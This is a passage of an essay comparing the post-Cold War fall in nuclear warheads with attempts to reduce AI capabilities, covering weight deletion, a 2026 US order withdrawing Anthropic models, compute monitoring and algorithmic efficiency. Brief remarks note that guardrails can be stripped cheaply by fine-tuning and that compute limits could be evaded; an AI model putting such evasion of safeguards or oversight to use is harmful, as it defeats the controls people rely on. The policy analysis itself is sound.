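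On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar operators, who saw something resembling a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading out to sea. Analysts disagree about how dangerous the episode was, and some think the warning system worked as it should. Russia's arsenal was by then less than half the size it had been ten years earlier, but the cuts did not prevent the alarm, and friendly relations with Washington probably did more to limit the danger.

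Governments have sometimes lowered this risk directly. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush took American bombers off round-the-clock alert, which gave leaders more time without removing any warheads. He also withdrew short-range weapons, which were especially dangerous because commanders near the front might have had to use them early or lose them. Those cuts probably made war less likely because of the kind of weapon withdrawn rather than the number.

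Meanwhile, more countries acquired nuclear weapons. In 1986 India had tested a nuclear device but had no deployed arsenal, Pakistan was still developing a bomb, and North Korea would not conduct its first test until 2006. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war over Kashmir the following year. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and in May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days. Their arsenals are tiny compared with the global peak of 70,000 warheads, but they created a new way for a nuclear war to begin.

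Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025), in *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, conclude that governments must focus "more on politics than on the qualities or quantities of weapons" to prevent nuclear war. In their account, states keep nuclear weapons because they fear invasion, attempts to overthrow their governments or a rival's military superiority. Better relations make restraint possible, and restraint can then improve relations further. This fits the end of the Cold War, when the danger eased before most of the warheads had gone.

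The natural reply is that politics can change much faster than arsenals. Relations between Moscow and Washington were good in the 1990s and terrible by 2022, and nobody can rebuild 50,000 warheads as quickly as relations can collapse. Smaller arsenals therefore limit the worst case when politics fails. Perkovich and colleagues partly accept this, since their main goal is to end "overkill" arsenals, which are larger than deterrence requires and would do more harm than the attack they are meant to prevent. But they also cite an estimate that 18 relatively low-yield weapons, used mainly on military targets in Northeast Asia, could kill 2.1 million people within weeks. The reply is therefore much stronger for the largest possible war than for a small one.

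### The ability to rebuild

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled, and technicians had taken them apart by the time it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. The government also destroyed the design documents. But the people who had built the bombs still knew how to make them, and the country kept enough highly enriched uranium for several more.

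South Africa gave up all its nuclear weapons but only part of its ability to build more. Its weapons programme had relied on the country's scientists from the start. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) recounts that South Africa educated them itself and sent some to American and European laboratories for training in peaceful nuclear technology, which they used to build weapons when they returned. The country's civilian nuclear industry continued after the weapons were gone.

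That ability could fade with time. In 1995 the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi, both at the University of Edinburgh, challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, they argued that building a bomb takes "tacit knowledge", practised skill that people cannot fully write down, like riding a bicycle. Textbooks would survive disarmament, but tacit knowledge disappears if the people who have it die without training successors, and a later generation would have to work much of it out again.

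MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* makes the argument at greater length, drawing on interviews with almost fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told the researchers that computer programs could not replace judgement, that a newcomer took five years to become useful, and that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The history of the first bombs gives their account some support. The first plan for Los Alamos was for 18 senior physicists and their assistants, but the laboratory ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans took to invent it.

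There are good objections, some of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise themselves. Some of the designers they interviewed were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress how much their experience mattered. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in the mid-1990s, other countries' first tests all seemed to have succeeded, which is surprising if the necessary skill is so hard to acquire. North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell well short of its planned yield. Later builders also know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make, and they can learn relevant skills in civilian nuclear industries. A state willing to accept a crude weapon may also need far less expertise.

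An American experiment in the 1960s supports the same conclusion. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. They did not have to build it, however, and much of the tacit skill is needed for building. Iran lacked some of that skill when it assembled its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to Carrigan, many broke apart until engineers discovered that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and that a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance them. Iran gained the missing knowledge by trial and error, probably within weeks.

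Losing skilled people would probably delay a return to nuclear weapons rather than prevent it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the skills might take two generations without weapons work to disappear. South Africa has gone 35 years without such work, but its bombs used the simplest design, in which one piece of uranium is fired into another, and lost skills matter least for that kind of weapon. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that lasting disarmament requires taking apart the whole system behind the weapons, including its institutions, materials and skills. The United States and Russia, however, kept their laboratories, their designers and large stocks of plutonium, so their capability fell by much less than their warhead counts.

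### Ord's estimate

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. This is his considered judgement, not a calculation. It covers only wars that would permanently destroy humanity's potential, and a nuclear war could kill billions of people without doing that. If, for illustration, the chance of an all-out war this century were 1 in 20, his figure would mean that about one such war in fifty would end in existential catastrophe.

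One reason Ord did not put the risk higher is that nobody had shown how a war fought with arsenals of roughly the present size could kill everyone, or made a convincing case that it could permanently destroy civilisation. Even the worst case in Xia and colleagues' study is consistent with this, since it leaves food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model and affects Australia and New Zealand much less than most countries.

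## Whether the lesson carries over to AI capabilities

The fourth premise is that people can reduce AI capabilities as they reduced warheads. Dismantling a warhead makes an arsenal smaller by one, but it is less clear what would count as reducing an AI capability. The phrase could mean at least four things.

A company can withdraw a model from customers or delete its weights, the file of numbers that holds what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware, so deletion works only if it reaches every copy. Developers can also try to remove a single skill, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, without changing the rest of the model. Governments can cut the available compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models.

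Deleting every copy of a model comes closest to dismantling a warhead. Withdrawing a model from service is more like taking bombers off alert, because the company keeps the weights and can switch the service back on. Companies usually deal with dangerous skills by adding guardrails that make a model refuse certain requests, but the model keeps the skills. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that people can remove common guardrails easily and cheaply by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further, on dangerous material.

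### A withdrawal that lasted 18 days

The clearest recent case of a government taking away an AI capability began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered them "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards.

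The government soon loosened the restrictions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable, which has the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more safeguards, returned to general release. Mythos returned only for American organisations the government had approved, according to Newsday. This was close to the arrangement Anthropic had chosen before the order. The company also promised to let federal officials test its future models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had meanwhile asked Anthropic's rival OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

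The government got Anthropic's two strongest models out of use within about a day, far faster than anyone has dismantled a missile force. But Anthropic evidently kept the weights, since both models were running again within three weeks. The government remained more closely involved in releases after the ban ended, but the capability was as great as before.

### Counting chips instead of models

Inspectors could count missiles because a missile is a large object that can only be in one place. Model weights are much harder to track. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading openly available models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips and saves earlier versions. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Even an inspector with full access to a model would struggle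 to classify it. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) notes that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory".

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would count AI chips instead. Under the agreement he describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of these chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes the compute limit easier to evade. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and only a few factories make them.

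START I used a similar shortcut by counting missiles and bombers instead of warheads. This worked fairly well because a warhead is of little use without something to carry it. Limits on large data centres could stop someone from training a new AI model, but they would do much less to stop someone from running one that already exists, because a trained model can run on a few chips.

Chips are also more concentrated than models. Two governments built nearly all the world's warheads, but in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Many models only a generation behind the best were free to download. But Klyman and Piliero also report that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's compute, so an agreement between the two countries could cover most of it.

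It is uncertain how long control over advanced chips would last. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, accept that one Taiwanese company dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But they expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and they cite large-scale smuggling of chips into China. Small evasions may also matter more than they did with warheads, because a tiny share of the world's chips could be enough for one dangerous training run, whereas a state that hid fifty warheads in 1990 would hardly have changed the nuclear balance.

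### What each side would have to give up

The superpowers could scrap thousands of surplus warheads and still deter each other, but there is no comparable surplus in AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a state's first nuclear weapon changes its position enormously, whereas AI becomes steadily more valuable as it performs better. A government that gave up its best model would lose a capability it was using.

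Reducing AI capabilities would also sacrifice civilian benefits. Warheads have no civilian use, and even nuclear power can be separated fairly clearly from weapons work, because reactors can produce electricity without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. Klyman and Piliero find no such boundary in AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Anthropic raised a similar commercial objection in June to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use*.

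Barnett's proposal avoids much of this difficulty by letting people keep using existing models and limiting only the training of more powerful ones. That would make it much easier to accept, but it would still be expensive because investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Monitors would also have to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, and Barnett thinks the technology for this still has to get beyond prototypes.

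The country in the lead would have a further reason to refuse. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that each could destroy the other. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly offers no comparable basis for restraint. This seems to be the most serious political difference, and better monitoring would not remove it.

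### Checks that a rival would trust

Nuclear inspectors could take physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they used a radiation detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and argue that no comparable test can show whether an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to understand how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

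Checks on chips look more promising. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and are visible to satellites, and chips could keep cryptographic records that prove how they were used without revealing the details. If rivals trusted none of these checks, Barnett suggests, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be the closest equivalent to watching a crew crush a missile, but it would also stop the chips from doing any useful work.

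Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Records detailed enough to expose a secret training run may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, or how a company organises its most valuable work. A government that fears this will restrict access. Its rival then has more doubts, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand even more intrusive inspections.

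He takes the pattern from nuclear history. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Hatz's review, discussed below, cites a more hopeful 2023 study by Baker, who thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and prepare early.

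### Model weights and weapon-making skill

Model weights do not deteriorate with disuse, unlike the bomb designers' skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied. The weights are a complete record of what the model learned, so a copy left on a drive for twenty years would work as well as it did when new, provided someone had hardware to run it. That person would need none of the skill that went into making the model.

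Training a new leading model takes practised skill, and Barnett thinks relatively few researchers can push the technology forward. If work on such models stopped for long enough, some of that skill might be lost, much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected would happen with bomb designers. But if AI systems can do the research, saved copies of those systems would preserve that skill too.

Chips are the part of an AI capability that is slow to rebuild because, unlike files, they cannot be copied. Advanced chip factories are among the most complex industrial plants in existence, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. However, a state that destroyed its chips might need fewer of them to regain the same capability as training methods improved.

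### How long a cut in compute would last

Suppose an agreement halves the compute that each country may use for training, while researchers keep finding methods that need less compute to reach the same performance. Once these methods have halved the compute required, developers can reach the old performance within the new limit. If the requirement halves every *H* months and the agreement leaves a fraction *f* of the original compute, better methods offset the cut after *H* × log₂(1/*f*) months, which is *H* months for a cut of one half.

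The newest published estimate is in Tadepalli (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines four earlier estimates into an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. At that rate the requirement halves in about 9 months, with a range of 4 to 20 months. Half the weight in the average goes to the cost of running models rather than training them, so it does not fit the example exactly. But one of the four estimates covers only the training of language models between 2012 and 2023, and its halving time is similar, at 8.4 months.

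Other researchers think progress is faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for all kinds of training, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks at the most efficient models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of performance. The table converts their annual rates into halving times.

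| Estimate | Halving time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, four estimates combined | 9 months | 4 to 20 months |
| Language-model training, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 3.8 months | 2.3 to 7.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 2 to 12 months |
| MIRI | 2 to 3 months | depends on the averaging method |

If governments cut training compute by 83 per cent, the same proportion by which the world's warhead count has fallen since 1986, Tadepalli's central figure implies that better methods would offset the cut in about 23 months. Governments would also need to tighten any limit on training compute regularly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

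An offset cut would still have delayed the growth in capability, even though it failed to keep capability below its starting level. The compute used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). After nine months at that pace, a developer with no limit would have more than three times its original compute, and nearly seven times as much as a developer that had accepted the cut and stayed at that level.

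The cut might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with older and newer model designs, and attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimates, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as models get bigger. If so, much of the apparent progress came from using more compute. Tadepalli estimates that the gains that do not depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, halving the compute needed for a given result would take nearly eight years.

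That is probably too slow. Epoch AI notes that the experiments were tiny and that the researchers extrapolated the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The experiments also left out most gains from better training data, and models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. The effect of halving compute would probably last months rather than years unless governments also restrict research, as Barnett proposes. Enforcing limits on research would be much harder than counting chips.

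### The argument over the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, selected through searches of academic databases and the web, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into studies of how governments first handled a transformative technology, of international security, of treaties and institutions, and of domestic safety rules. None of these groups is specifically about reducing an existing capability, although some of the works on treaties discuss the INF Treaty and START.

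Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides cautionary examples of failed approaches, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such failure was the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Hatz excluded works that did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendations, so her selection probably favours authors who already thought the comparison worthwhile. Her conclusion is also modest, since a history can teach useful lessons without showing that anyone could repeat its results.

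Dodge and Hochberg reject the comparison most firmly. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a type of weapon that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology that countries need for economic as well as military strength. They also expect China to cheat on any agreement, and would rather the United States and its allies deny it advanced chips, manufacturing tools and expertise. Their argument is more persuasive for models than for chips. Export controls work only if someone can keep track of where chips go, so Dodge and Hochberg are relying on governments to do some of the counting that they consider hopeless in a treaty.

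Horowitz and Kahn share the objection but prefer ordinary regulation, with bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization setting standards for particular uses. They see export controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up, and the halved-compute example supports at most that conclusion.

Other writers look for narrower lessons. Klyman and Piliero want agreements about behaviour, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres without requiring either navy to give up ships. An AI version could require countries to report dangerous incidents or announce large training runs. Daley also considers an agreement to declare such runs, which would give each side warning without capping what it could build. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and recommend starting with openness about military research.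 These measures would require much less of governments than cuts would. They also fit current politics better, since Trump said after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 that he and Xi favoured guardrails for AI. But they draw on nuclear diplomacy that made accidents and surprises less likely, which was separate from the fall in warheads.

### Reducing a capability and preventing one

Most serious proposals for limiting AI aim to prevent new capabilities because, as Barnett explains, stopping a dangerous model's training would be far easier than controlling the model once it exists. Governments would then have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run it, and they could never be sure they had found every copy.

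The warhead count fell because the United States and Russia reduced a stock of weapons they already had, and both remained nuclear powers. The fall is therefore evidence about reducing existing stocks, rather than about preventing countries from developing weapons. Nuclear history also includes attempts at prevention, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on nuclear tests, but these have to be judged separately because the warhead count provides little evidence of whether they worked.

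Two AI companies recently withheld models they had already trained, which limited who could use the capabilities but did not remove them. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Days later Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Preventing these capabilities would have meant stopping before the training runs.
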